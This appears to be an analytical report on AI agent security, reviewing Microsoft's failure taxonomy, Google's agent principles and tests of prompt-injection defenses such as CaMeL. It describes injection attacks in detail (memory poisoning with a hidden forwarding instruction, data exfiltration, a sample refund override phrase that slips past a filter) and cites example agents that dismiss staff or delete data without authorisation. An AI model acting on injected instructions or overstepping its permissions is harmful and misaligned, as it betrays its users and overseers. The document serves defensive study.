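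A security team that read only the security half of the list would miss the entry about records, which investigators also rely on after an attack. Bryan and colleagues reduce this risk by recommending logs for both purposes in their general advice.

STRIDE is little help in finding many of the safety failures, such as misinterpretation of instructions. For example, a user discussing a customer's record in a database tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. Going through the six threats is unlikely to make anyone think of an ambiguous "it", though an analyst could stretch denial of service to cover the lost data.

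Bias and lost organisational knowledge are even further from conventional security problems. An agent that stores a user's misogynistic views in its memory and repeats them back to him hasn't given anyone unauthorised access to anything. A company's staff may forget how to do its accounts after an agent has done them perfectly for years. Microsoft's taxonomy clearly handles these problems better than STRIDE does, and here it explicitly draws on the Responsible AI Standard.

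### The manager who only wanted advice

One of the security failures on the list involves no attacker and no obvious breach. A manager asks an agent for advice on an underperforming employee. The agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissing him is the best solution. It processes the termination and removes his access to the company's systems without consulting the manager.

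Bryan and colleagues call this excessive agency, which they define as giving an agent so little direction and so few limits that it does more than anyone expects. Nobody has stolen data, and the personnel system still works. The case for calling the dismissal a security failure is that it was inappropriate and so violated integrity, which Microsoft's older list of properties defines as changing data and resources only "in appropriate ways by appropriate people".

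By that reasoning, the deleted table is also a security failure, but Microsoft put it under safety. Microsoft also put its prioritization example there, in which an agent assigned to add new entries to a database deletes all the existing ones to make room when storage runs low. In all three cases, an agent with permission to change important records makes a destructive change that nobody wanted. The distinction between security and safety doesn't explain why Microsoft classified one of the three differently.

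A security engineer would immediately notice that an agent meant to give advice didn't need the power to dismiss people. Without that power, it could only have made a bad suggestion. Removing unneeded powers is the principle of least privilege, and it works here even if nobody understands why the agent chose dismissal. It helps less with the database agents, whose jobs require them to change records, though a rule could still stop them from deleting a whole table without approval.

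Bryan and colleagues define misalignment as an agent departing from what its user or creator wants in order to serve some other intent or purpose. They accept that this can happen without an attack, through problems in the model or its data. But their taxonomy lists misalignment as one of the eight effects, not as a failure mode, so it has no entry, description or scenario of its own.

Of the ten entries that list effects, all six security failures include misalignment and none of the four safety failures do. Even the prioritization entry omits it, though one of its examples is a laboratory agent that keeps making a harmful compound while people are in the room because it has put its experiment ahead of their safety. This is one of the taxonomy's clearest cases of misalignment. According to these lists, only attackers cause misalignment, which contradicts the definition a few pages earlier.

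Bryan and colleagues deliberately left out failures inherited from the model unless the agent added something new. They included hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, because an agent may act on it. In their example, an agent invents a melting point that is too high and damages laboratory equipment by overheating a sample. The same argument applies to misalignment, since an agent's wrong aims may come from its model, but tools let the agent act on them. An entry for misalignment would have encouraged designers to look for its causes and test for it, whereas they could easily read an effect as something to prevent by keeping attackers out.

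### Seven kinds of control

Microsoft's announcement refers to suggested mitigations for each category of harm. Bryan and colleagues organise their advice differently, under seven general headings:

- **Identity:** each agent has its own identifier, so that a company can set its permissions and trace its actions.
- **Memory:** designers separate different kinds of memory, limit which parts of the system can read or write to each, and let users see and correct what an agent has stored.
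- **Control flow:** fixed rules ensure that security checks run, and restrict the tools and data an agent can use in particular circumstances.
- **Isolation:** the agent can reach only the data, screens or physical spaces that its job requires.
- **User interface:** people get enough information to give informed consent.
- **Logs:** the system records what agents do, for users who want an explanation and for staff watching for attacks.
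- **XPIA:** the system places less trust in outside data and uses techniques to help the model distinguish data from instructions.

Much of this advice follows principles that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. The advice on memory and isolation applies least privilege, and the fixed rules on control flow put limits outside the model, as the red team had recommended in January. Bryan and colleagues also follow the SDL in addressing problems early. They want developers to consider the failures during design, when it is still possible to move a trust boundary.

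Microsoft acknowledges that these controls have a drawback, because people use agents for their freedom to decide how to do a task, and every fixed rule removes some of that freedom. It is also cautious about relying on user consent, citing cookie banners and attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until she approves one. An approval step protects the user only if she reads it and can understand what she is approving.

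The headings cover the security failures much better than the safety failures. Several of the measures would limit the damage from a misunderstood instruction, and good logs would help the employees in court, but none would help the company that has forgotten how to do its accounts or the man who has fallen in love with his AI assistant.

### What the poisoned memory proved

In the red team's attack on its GPT-4o email assistant, cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA) led to memory poisoning and then to a leak. The assistant had separate memories for procedures, past events and facts, and could choose what to store. It saved the attacker's forwarding instruction as a fact.

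Of the 30 test emails, ten called for a reply, ten for a notification to the user and ten for no action. The attack's success rates, 40 per cent at first and over 80 per cent after the change to the system instructions, cover only the ten emails that called for a reply, which were all about internal code. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. A plainer version of the attack was easier to spot because the assistant often mentioned in its reply that it was forwarding the message. Adding the word "quietly" to a more elaborate instruction made the forwarding much harder to notice.

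The researchers chose the ten emails to match the attack, so they weren't a random sample of the mail such an assistant receives. Even if they had been, four successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The researchers also don't report trying the attack against any defenses. In the version of the message printed in the paper, the sender's address belongs to the same company as the recipient's, so the experiment doesn't show that the assistant would have stored the same instruction from an obvious stranger. A security engineer would also ask how the attacker had obtained or forged a colleague's address.

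The increase is more convincing than either figure alone because the researchers could see that it came from the assistant checking its memory more often. This supports a warning about agents with memories. Microsoft's red team later reinforced that warning when it frequently found poisoned memories in working systems.

Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside approval before the assistant stores a memory, and checking that a stored memory is relevant and accurate before the assistant acts on it. Approval would probably stop this attack if the person approving read carefully, but a user who has to confirm every memory may soon stop reading them. Checking relevance is harder. The planted instruction was about handling emails on the company's code and came up when the assistant was answering such emails, so it would pass any simple test of relevance.

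## May to October 2025: Google's three principles for agents

Microsoft's taxonomy listed 27 ways an agent can fail. A month later, Díaz and colleagues at Google named only two main risks, rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure, and focused mostly on designs that would limit the damage from both.

Rogue actions can result from prompt injections, from misunderstandings such as the email to the wrong Mike, or from an agent misreading its surroundings. For instance, the agent might mistake the purpose of a button on a complicated website and buy something by accident. The damage depends on what the agent is able to do.

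Sensitive data disclosure usually starts with an injection too. The attacker leads the agent through a series of steps to find a secret and then send it out of the system. The agent might put the secret in the address of a web page it visits, or in the message attached to a code change.

The two risks overlap, since the email to the wrong Mike is a rogue action that also discloses data. Categories this broad avoid Microsoft's awkward choices between security and safety, but they are much less useful for thinking of particular failures.

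### Human controllers

Google's principles are that agents must have well-defined human controllers, that their powers must have limits, and that people must be able to observe their actions and planning.

The rule on human controllers requires a system to identify which people may direct the agent and to distinguish their instructions from everything else it reads. It must also ask them before it does anything critical or irreversible, such as deleting large amounts of data, making a big payment or changing security settings. The older idea behind this rule is authentication, combined with Hardy's point that a program should track on whose behalf it is using its authority. The connection to Hardy is an inference, because Díaz and colleagues mention neither him nor the confused deputy.

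The main addition concerns agents that several people share. Such an agent needs its own identity and clear rules about who may do what, so that one colleague can't accidentally set off an action that affects another. Anyone who is passed a customized agent should be able to see how the customization changes its behavior.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objects in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* that Google's paper asks developers whether their agent can clearly distinguish trusted from untrusted input, as if some agents could. Díaz and colleagues admit elsewhere that current models can't do this rigorously. Willison's objection is fair, but software outside the model can satisfy part of the principle that agents must tell instructions apart. For example, if a payment requires the user to click a button in the application, text in an email can't authorize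 it.

### Limited powers

Díaz and colleagues explicitly link the limits on an agent's powers to older practice, writing that the principle "extends traditional least privilege". Under the traditional rule, an email assistant whose job includes reading and sending mail can do both at any time. Google wants its permissions to depend on the user's current request as well as on its job. If a user asks only for a summary of her inbox, the system switches off sending until she asks for something else, so a stranger's instruction to forward a contract fails. Like the traditional rule, this helps less when she asks the assistant to answer her mail, because it then needs permission to send.

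Díaz and colleagues think agents need this stricter rule because they work in open-ended settings and make reasoning errors. They also want a fixed limit on permissions that an agent can't raise for itself, and a way for users to inspect and withdraw those permissions. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, wrote that security leaders are often surprised at how much a "1980s-style security control" helps with agents (Chuvakin (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter for security chiefs). Saltzer and Schroeder had already published that control in 1975.

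Unlike the original rule, the extension depends on working out what the user currently intends. Willison could think of only one way to do this, adding more AI to adjust the permissions, and he worried that an injection could influence that AI too.

### Observable actions and planning

Observability builds on the older practice of auditing, which means keeping a record of who did what. STRIDE's entry on repudiation covers the same need. Díaz and colleagues say developers must strengthen auditing, authentication and authorization infrastructure for agents, but they don't mention STRIDE.

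Google wants more detail than an ordinary audit log, which might record only that the agent sent an email at 10:14. The log should also include what the agent had read, which tools it called and with what inputs, and ideally the intermediate steps of its reasoning. These logs need protection because they will contain private data. Developers should also label every action the agent can take, for example as one that only reads data or one that changes something. Willison liked this principle best because he is less likely to notice that an agent has been hijacked if he can't see what it is doing.

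Google's treatment of records is closer to STRIDE than Microsoft's, because Microsoft's taxonomy listed missing records among the safety failures. In September, Chuvakin (2025) made the link to older software security practice clearer in *AI agent security*, which advised companies to "go old school" with authentication, authorization and auditability. He also counted defense in depth as a fourth principle.

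### The policy engine

Díaz and colleagues use defense in depth to put the principles into practice, citing Google's 2020 book on secure and reliable systems for the idea. They combine a policy engine with defenses that use AI models.

Google's example is a spending limit for an agent that buys office equipment. When the model proposes a purchase, the policy engine intercepts it before the order reaches the shop. One possible rule allows purchases under $100, asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500, and blocks anything over $500. The rule applies in the same way whether the model proposed the purchase because of a prompt injection or because it misread the request. Engineers can test the rule with a few prices and know how it will behave.

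However, the rule applies to each purchase separately, so an agent could spend $540 on six purchases of $90 each without the engine asking the user about any of them. To stop this, the engine would have to add up earlier purchases, and Díaz and colleagues allow for rules that consider the agent's previous actions.

The engine needs reliable information about each action, which Chuvakin says comes from an "action manifest" that describes properties such as the action's effects and the types of data involved. In his example, a user wants an agent to set up a virtual machine, but an injected instruction tells it to delete all databases. The engine uses the manifest to determine what the action would do and blocks it. This is an easy case because hardly anyone wants an agent to delete every database.

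Díaz and colleagues call the hard case "summarize and send". An office worker asks her assistant to summarize a contract and email the summary to a client. But a document could also contain a hidden instruction to send its contents to a stranger. Both times, the assistant reads a document and sends a message outside the company, so a rule about that sequence must either block the worker's email or allow the theft.

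A better rule would depend on where the document came from. Díaz and colleagues suggest blocking external email when the agent has just processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. But an attacker may use a trusted supplier's hacked account, which the system would have no reason to flag. Even if the engine asks for approval, the user has to notice that the recipient is wrong. Willison approved of asking only about risky actions, so that users don't tire of the questions.

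### Defenses that use models

Since fixed rules can't settle cases like "summarize and send", Google adds defenses that take account of meaning. Díaz and colleagues describe three techniques:

- **Adversarial training:** during development, engineers show the model many examples of attacks and train it to ignore the planted instructions or flag them. They often mark off the parts of the prompt as well, to help the model recognize which text it should obey.
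- **Guard models:** a separate model, usually smaller, examines inputs or outputs for signs of an attack, such as a sentence in a customer's document that reads like a command.
- **Plan checks:** a model looks at what the agent proposes to do and estimates how likely the plan is to end badly. A high estimate can send the plan to a person for review or bring stricter rules into force.

In the case of the stolen summary, a guard model might spot the hidden instruction, and a plan check might notice that the user never mentioned the recipient, but either could miss the attack. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks can fool models in unpredictable ways, so these defenses aren't enough for critical or irreversible actions. They also reject relying on rules alone, because rules strict enough to stop every attack would block much of the work people want agents to do.

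Where the rules must permit an action, a filter that catches most attacks still prevents some harm, as Gmail's filters do. Willison therefore went too far in doubting that defenses without guarantees were worth adding at all. His doubt is much better justified when an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through. The limits on what the agent can do then matter more than the quality of the filter.

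Google tests both kinds of defense continually. Engineers rerun old attacks to check that earlier fixes still work, and they try variations on known attacks. Red teams and outside researchers look for new ones.

### Shostack's review

Adam Shostack reviewed the paper in *Google's approach to AI Agents*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He thought it worked as a high-level threat model, although Google hadn't called it one. The paper describes a typical agent, what can go wrong and what to do about it, so a developer could use it as a template and fill in the threats to a particular product. Companies choosing a supplier could also use it to judge whether they would need to add their own protections.

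He joked about how obvious it was that an agent's powers must be limited, but pointed out that nobody seemed to have said so about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Developers using MCP had to arrange much of the authentication and authorization themselves, and he expected many to do it badly.

One of Shostack's two complaints was that the paper doesn't make clear which protections Google provides and which its customers must build. He thought most of the testing fell to the customers, but the paper gives Google's own bug bounty as an example of involving outside researchers.

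Shostack also complained about the word "alignment", which Díaz and colleagues use for agent actions that reasonably match what the user intends. He asked whose interests the agent would serve if the travel company Expedia used Google's Gemini model to sell him a ticket. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had elsewhere defined alignment by human values and society's goals, and misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. These definitions can conflict, because an agent that steers Shostack towards a more expensive flight may be doing what Expedia wants rather than what he intends.

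Google does not appear to have replied directly. Díaz and colleagues had promised a longer white paper with more technical detail, which might have settled some of this. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a later addition to the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), refers readers to a "detailed white paper", but that may mean the May paper.

### How the principles entered SAIF

The three principles appeared in the May paper by Díaz and colleagues, who say their approach is in line with SAIF. The six elements of the 2023 framework don't include the principles. Google added them in SAIF 2.0, which it announced on 6 October 2025 in a post by two of its security executives (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*).

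Some of the content probably did come from SAIF. In its guidance on agents, Google lists controls for user approval, permissions and observability, and labels only observability as new. This suggests that the SAIF Risk Map already contained the other two, and that Díaz and colleagues developed them into principles. Google also recommends "reference monitors" to limit what an agent reveals when it fills in a form, for example. The term is Anderson's, from 1972, though it had long been common in computer security.

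In SAIF 2.0, Google recommends user approval for any action that changes a user's data or acts on the user's behalf. This is stricter than the May paper, in which Díaz and colleagues reserved approval for critical or irreversible actions. An assistant that followed the newer advice literally would ask for approval before sending every email, which could cause the fatigue that Willison wanted to avoid.

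The agent risk map in SAIF 2.0 divides rogue actions into accidental and malicious ones. In Google's malicious example, a calendar invitation contains a hidden rule that opens the user's front door when she later says an unrelated word. Google says accidental rogue actions are "sometimes known as misalignment" and attributes them to mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment. This only partly answers Shostack's question about the word "misalignment". Google's account describes an agent that tries to help and gets something wrong, which is quite different from DeepMind's idea of a system that knowingly causes harm.

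Google answers his question about responsibility more clearly in the map. It assigns sensitive data disclosure to both the companies that create models and those that build products with them. It assigns rogue actions, and all three agent controls, only to the companies that build products. That makes sense for permissions, which a model's creator can't set for somebody else's application, but less sense for misalignment. If an agent misunderstands people because of how its model was trained, the product's developer can limit the damage but can't retrain the model.

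Kotsovinos and Flynn also announced that Google would donate the map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI and was adding security features based on the three principles to its own agents. The same post introduced CodeMender, an agent that finds the cause of a vulnerability and writes a fix. Other agents criticize the fix, and a person gives the final approval.

### What the AI bug bounty pays for

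The same day, Google launched a separate bug bounty for AI, which pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI products. It had begun extending its existing bounties to AI in 2023 (Google, 2023). Under an earlier version of the scheme, set out in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a prompt injection qualified for a reward if it changed a victim's account without the victim seeing it, but getting a chatbot to produce forbidden or false content in one's own session did not.

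The new programme keeps that distinction. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google pays the most for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that bonuses can raise the reward to $30,000. Both outlets report that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope.

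Taken literally, this would exclude injection, the attack that worries Google most. But the qualifying bugs in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that emails a summary of someone's mail to the attacker. Google classifies an injection by its effect, so one that opens a door is a security flaw, while one that only makes the model write something offensive is a content problem.

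Kotsovinos and Flynn want people to report content problems through each product's feedback button, because it records the context and model version that Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model. Paying for such reports was also difficult in practice. According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google planned grants for research on jailbreaks, partly to learn how to judge their impact and recognize when two people had reported the same one.

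The bounty covers less than the definition of a rogue action. A researcher who reported that an agent had emailed the wrong Mike would probably earn nothing, because no attack was involved. Microsoft's bug bar for machine learning had similarly left out accidents. Google's reasons are sensible, but money directs researchers' attention, and nobody has a comparable incentive to find out how often agents misunderstand their users. At an AI event for invited researchers in Tokyo in April 2025, participants filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

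### An agent in the browser

In December 2025 Google explained how it was protecting an agent that can click and type on websites in Chrome. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the design builds on Google's principles for agents and on Chrome's older protections. One of these is the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. An agent that works across several sites can undo that separation by reading a page on one site and typing what it learned into another.

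Under a design called Agent Origin Sets, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site belongs on the reading list, and the grocery site where the agent fills a cart belongs on both. If a comment under the recipe contains an instruction to open the user's webmail, the agent can't reach that site, because it is on neither list, unless it passes a separate check for relevance to the task.

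A separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic also compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The Critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so the comment can't reach it directly. The checks that decide which sites belong on the lists also receive no unfiltered web content. This is a good but incomplete answer to Willison's worry that an injection could influence any AI that sets permissions. The planning model has still read the comment, which may influence the actions it proposes.

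The isolation can also keep the Critic from catching a bad instruction. If the comment includes an instruction to add six jars of saffron, the grocer is a permitted site, saffron is a plausible ingredient, and the Critic may have no access to the fact that the recipe calls for only a pinch. The user's last chance to notice is at checkout, where the agent is supposed to ask her before paying.

Parker describes several other protections. Chrome asks before the agent visits a site listed as sensitive, such as a bank's, and before it signs in with a saved password. Another model checks every page for injections, and an ordinary software check prevents the agent from inventing web addresses that could carry private data. Chrome's first version simplified the full design, keeping only the list of sites where the agent could both read and type. Google's automated red team measures how often attacks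 succeed, but Parker gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each protection contributes.

Google Cloud has turned similar ideas into products for other companies. *What's new in IAM* describes an extension of Google Cloud's zero trust proxy to agents and an Agent Gateway that can apply policies to every connection between agents and their tools. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google's platform for business agents also uses a "semantic policy engine" that compares proposed actions with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language. Such an engine can handle "summarize and send" better than a fixed rule, but because it interprets intent, it loses some of the predictability that made the original policy engine attractive.

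### The $10,000 refund

In August 2026 Google published a sample customer service agent that can issue refunds, with code that developers can run. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) imagine a customer with a damaged $149 order who tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and print the server's settings, which may include passwords. They argue that telling the model never to refund more than the order total isn't a security boundary, because a prompt injection can override that instruction. Zero trust had meant not trusting a device just because of its location, but they use the term to mean assuming that an attacker can trick the model.

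The design puts three protections outside the model. The agent signs every change it makes to the database, so if someone later alters a $149 refund to $10,000, the signature no longer matches. This protects the record but doesn't stop a tricked agent from signing a $10,000 refund itself. Any code the agent writes runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no network connection and a five-second time limit. A gateway checks messages and database commands against fixed rules.

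The gateway is supposed to stop the bad refund, but the code printed in the post does this poorly. It searches messages for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The customer's message begins "Ignore all previous instructions", so it matches none of the phrases and gets through. The gateway then blocks any command that updates an order unless the command contains the characters "149.00". That stops the $10,000 refund, but it would allow a refund of $9,149.00 and block a correct refund of $134.10 after a restocking fee.

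This is demonstration code for a single order, and a real shop would presumably write something better. Still, Google's engineers had spent years replacing searches for suspicious text with structures that made the mistake impossible. Here, that would mean treating the refund as a number and comparing it with the order's total. Saboo and Dong recommend automated tests to keep later changes from weakening the rules, and they provide four. All four pass because none of them includes the customer's actual message or an amount like $9,149.

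## Late 2025 to mid-2026: tests of the inherited assumptions

Much of the 2025 guidance depends on three assumptions from ordinary software: that a system can keep instructions apart from data, that its trust boundaries stay where the designers drew them, and that a person's approval is a dependable last check. Both companies had reservations about these assumptions. Díaz and colleagues conceded that current models don't rigorously separate instructions from outside content, and Bryan and colleagues worried about users who approve everything. Over the following year, outside researchers and Microsoft itself published evidence against all three.

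### Why prompt injection isn't SQL injection

When Google launched its Secure AI Framework in 2023, it compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text from a search box becomes part of a database command. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because in both cases developers mistakenly join trusted and untrusted text.

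In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, writes that many web security specialists misunderstand prompt injection because they expect the two attacks to work the same way. His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score each CV. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview, and the model follows it.

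Prompt injection resembles SQL injection so far, but the remedy is different. A parameterized query separates commands from data whatever the user types, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. Developers can filter the text, mark parts of it as data or train the model to give some instructions priority. In David C's view, these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and quite possibly nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterized queries eliminated SQL injection.

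This argument isn't conclusive. People also read instructions and other text with the same eyes, and they mostly tell them apart. A model might learn to do so very reliably. But security engineers want a guarantee that holds against an attacker, and a good record on ordinary text doesn't provide one.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's confused compiler could be fixed because its programmers knew which authority each task required. With a language model, engineers should expect some attacks to succeed and should limit the damage. They should assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If that access would be intolerable, they may have to do the job without a language model.

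He also recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An email assistant that has just opened a stranger's message could then do only what the stranger may do, which doesn't include fetching a contract. This works no matter how cleverly the stranger words the message. But an assistant told to "answer everyone who asked about the project this week" may need a date from a shared folder that the people asking can't open. The rule would block this too, unless the designers made an exception.

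David C is most skeptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can endlessly reword a message. Google's sample refund agent, published eight months later, relied on such a filter. David C thinks logs are more useful, because attackers usually need several attempts and a series of failed tool calls may reveal someone still refining an attack.

### Attackers who adapt

Two months before the NCSC's warning, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but the earlier tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated ones. When attackers could adapt to each defense and use a lot of computing power, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time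 against most of the 12.

These figures don't measure how often attackers hijack agents in practice. Some of the defenses were meant to stop users from extracting forbidden content, which is a different problem, and Nasr and colleagues warn that the results aren't comparable across defenses. They also gave the attacker generous resources and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defense. Security researchers normally do this because attackers can keep working on a defense after a company releases it.

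More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defenses. In the scenarios where the researchers compared people with an automated search, the people collectively succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a failed attack wouldn't prove that a defense is robust, which was Anderson's objection to tiger teams in 1972.

The results count against the model-based half of Google's design. The 12 defenses included two techniques that Díaz and colleagues had recommended (extra training against attacks and separate models that look for them), and also Google's commercial filter, Model Armor. But Díaz and colleagues had already said that such defenses weren't enough for critical actions. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

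A later test gives some support to the view that better models will solve the problem. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker attacker, who learns only whether each attempt worked and has six rounds to improve it. When agents had no added defense, the attacks succeeded 52 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 9 per cent on the newer GPT-5.4-mini and 2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models evidently resist this kind of attacker much better, but the test doesn't show how they would do against one with the resources that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

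Ma and colleagues also found that the user's request affects how often attacks succeed. Some of their requests specify everything, such as changing an address to one the user supplies. Others leave the choice of action to outside text, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list" with a link to a web page. With the benchmark's standard attack and no defense, GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker's instructions in 43 per cent of cases of the first kind and 88 per cent of the second, though the second had only 24 cases.

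In the to-do list example, the user wants the agent to take instructions from the page. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish instructions from data wouldn't be safe, because it would also have to know which instructions the user had written. This problem is more basic than the one parameterized queries solved, because a search term is never supposed to contain a command.

### CaMeL puts the separation outside the model

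Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich had proposed a different approach in early 2025, called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). It uses ordinary software to keep instructions and data apart, rather than trying to teach the model to separate them. Christoph Kern, who had helped remove SQL injection from Google's web applications, is one of CaMeL's ten authors.

As Willison explains, CaMeL extends a design he proposed in 2023 that uses two models. The first, the privileged model, sees the user's request but no outside text, and plans what to do. The second, the quarantined model, reads the outside text but can't use any tools. Suppose an office worker asks her assistant to reply to the latest email with the project deadline. The privileged model might write a short program like this one, which is a simplified illustration:

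```
message  = latest_email()
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Where should the reply go?", message)
deadline = look_up_calendar("project deadline")
send_email(to=address, body=deadline)
```

An instruction in the email to forward a contract never reaches the model that wrote the program, and the program has no step that fetches a contract. But the email could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, which was the flaw in Willison's original design.

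CaMeL deals with this by running the program in its own interpreter, which tracks where every value came from. Here it records that the address came from an email and so may be untrustworthy. Before sending anything, it checks a policy, which might allow mail to known addresses and require the worker's approval for any other. The "capabilities" in CaMeL's name are labels attached to each value that show its source and who may read it. Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy was also called a capability, but it was difficult to apply to a model, which may not keep track of whose authority it is using. CaMeL's interpreter tracks this instead.

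The design closely resembles a parameterized query, because outside text can fill in a blank but can't add a command. Kern worked on both, so a direct influence is likely, though Willison mentions only that CaMeL borrows established ideas from security engineering, such as capabilities and data flow analysis. He called CaMeL the first credible defense he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

### What CaMeL costs

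CaMeL's developers claimed that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated banking, messaging and travel tools while attackers plant instructions in what they read. Nasr and colleagues didn't include CaMeL among their 12 defenses, and five of them had helped to develop it. The tests by Ma and colleagues are therefore better evidence, because none of them worked on CaMeL. They ran AgentDojo with their own adaptive attacks:

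| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Attacks that succeeded, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

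CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but it lowered the agents' task completion rates by 25 to 51 percentage points even when nobody was attacking them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that loss seems to outweigh the added security, at least against an attacker this limited, because the model already resisted almost every attack.

These results come from single runs on 57 tasks, so small differences mean little. All five models are also fairly small, and a stronger one might write better programs. The drop in completed tasks varied with the type of work. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed as many travel tasks with CaMeL as without it. All the attacks that got past CaMeL were also in the travel tasks.

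CaMeL loses so much usefulness partly because the privileged model has to plan the task before the email has been read. It can plan "reply with the deadline" but not "do whatever John asks in his message". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by researchers from Google, Microsoft, IBM and elsewhere, openly accepts the same limitation. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, quotes the paper's aim of preventing agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), found that most of the 41 defenses it covered couldn't support tasks that depend on what the agent finds along the way, and that 33 of them required extra computation.

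CaMeL also needs someone to write and update its policies. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) expect this to become unmanageable in a company with hundreds of tools, each with its own rules. They work for a security start-up and offer little evidence for their proposed improvements, but they raise another reasonable objection. CaMeL restricts what the agent does, but an assistant's summary of a document may still repeat a planted instruction, and the person reading it may follow that instruction.

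Planning is much harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the privileged model plan for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan covered situations that didn't arise. The system retained up to 57 per cent of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

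An attacker couldn't add steps to these plans, but could still influence which of the planned steps ran. In one test, the plan allowed the agent to dismiss a cookie banner, so the agent clicked an advertisement disguised as one and was taken to an attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues conclude that separating the models protects the structure of a plan but not the information used to choose between its branches. They left out CaMeL's policies on data because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

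*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in agents, reports a worse result for a control in the style of CaMeL: the researchers couldn't distinguish its protection from having no added defense. They had kept only CaMeL's principle of deriving the rules from the user's request, and applied it to the commands an agent runs on a computer. They restrict their conclusion to this adaptation, so the result is little evidence about CaMeL itself, but it does suggest that companies can't expect the same protection from a simplified version.

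The most promising newer result concerns ROPE, which also checks where sensitive values came from. Ma and colleagues found that, on a set of more open-ended tasks, ROPE reduced the completion rate from 47 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 37 to 25 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ROPE, at most 3 per cent of attacks succeeded. Four of the team also developed ROPE, so it still needs an independent test of the kind CaMeL has had.

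### Trust boundaries that move

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) asks engineers to draw a system's trust boundaries before they write its code. In February 2026, Microsoft announced an extension, SDL for AI, in *Microsoft SDL: Evolving security practices for an AI-powered world*, writing that AI "dissolves the discrete trust zones assumed by traditional SDL".

Microsoft explains that an AI system can take in unsafe input from prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, its memory and outside services, and that it mixes all its input. A company may label one document confidential and another public, but once an agent has read both, engineers can't tell from either label how to treat the text it produces. Microsoft also says that models and tools change too fast for its traditional reviews to keep up.

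Microsoft lists six areas of new guidance and tools:

- **Threat modeling for AI**, which looks for threats and defenses particular to AI.
- **Observability**, so that staff can see what a system is doing and notice risks.
- **Memory protections** for sensitive data that a system stores or reuses.
- **Agent identity and access control**, particularly where several agents work together.
- **Model publishing**, meaning a process for releasing and managing models.
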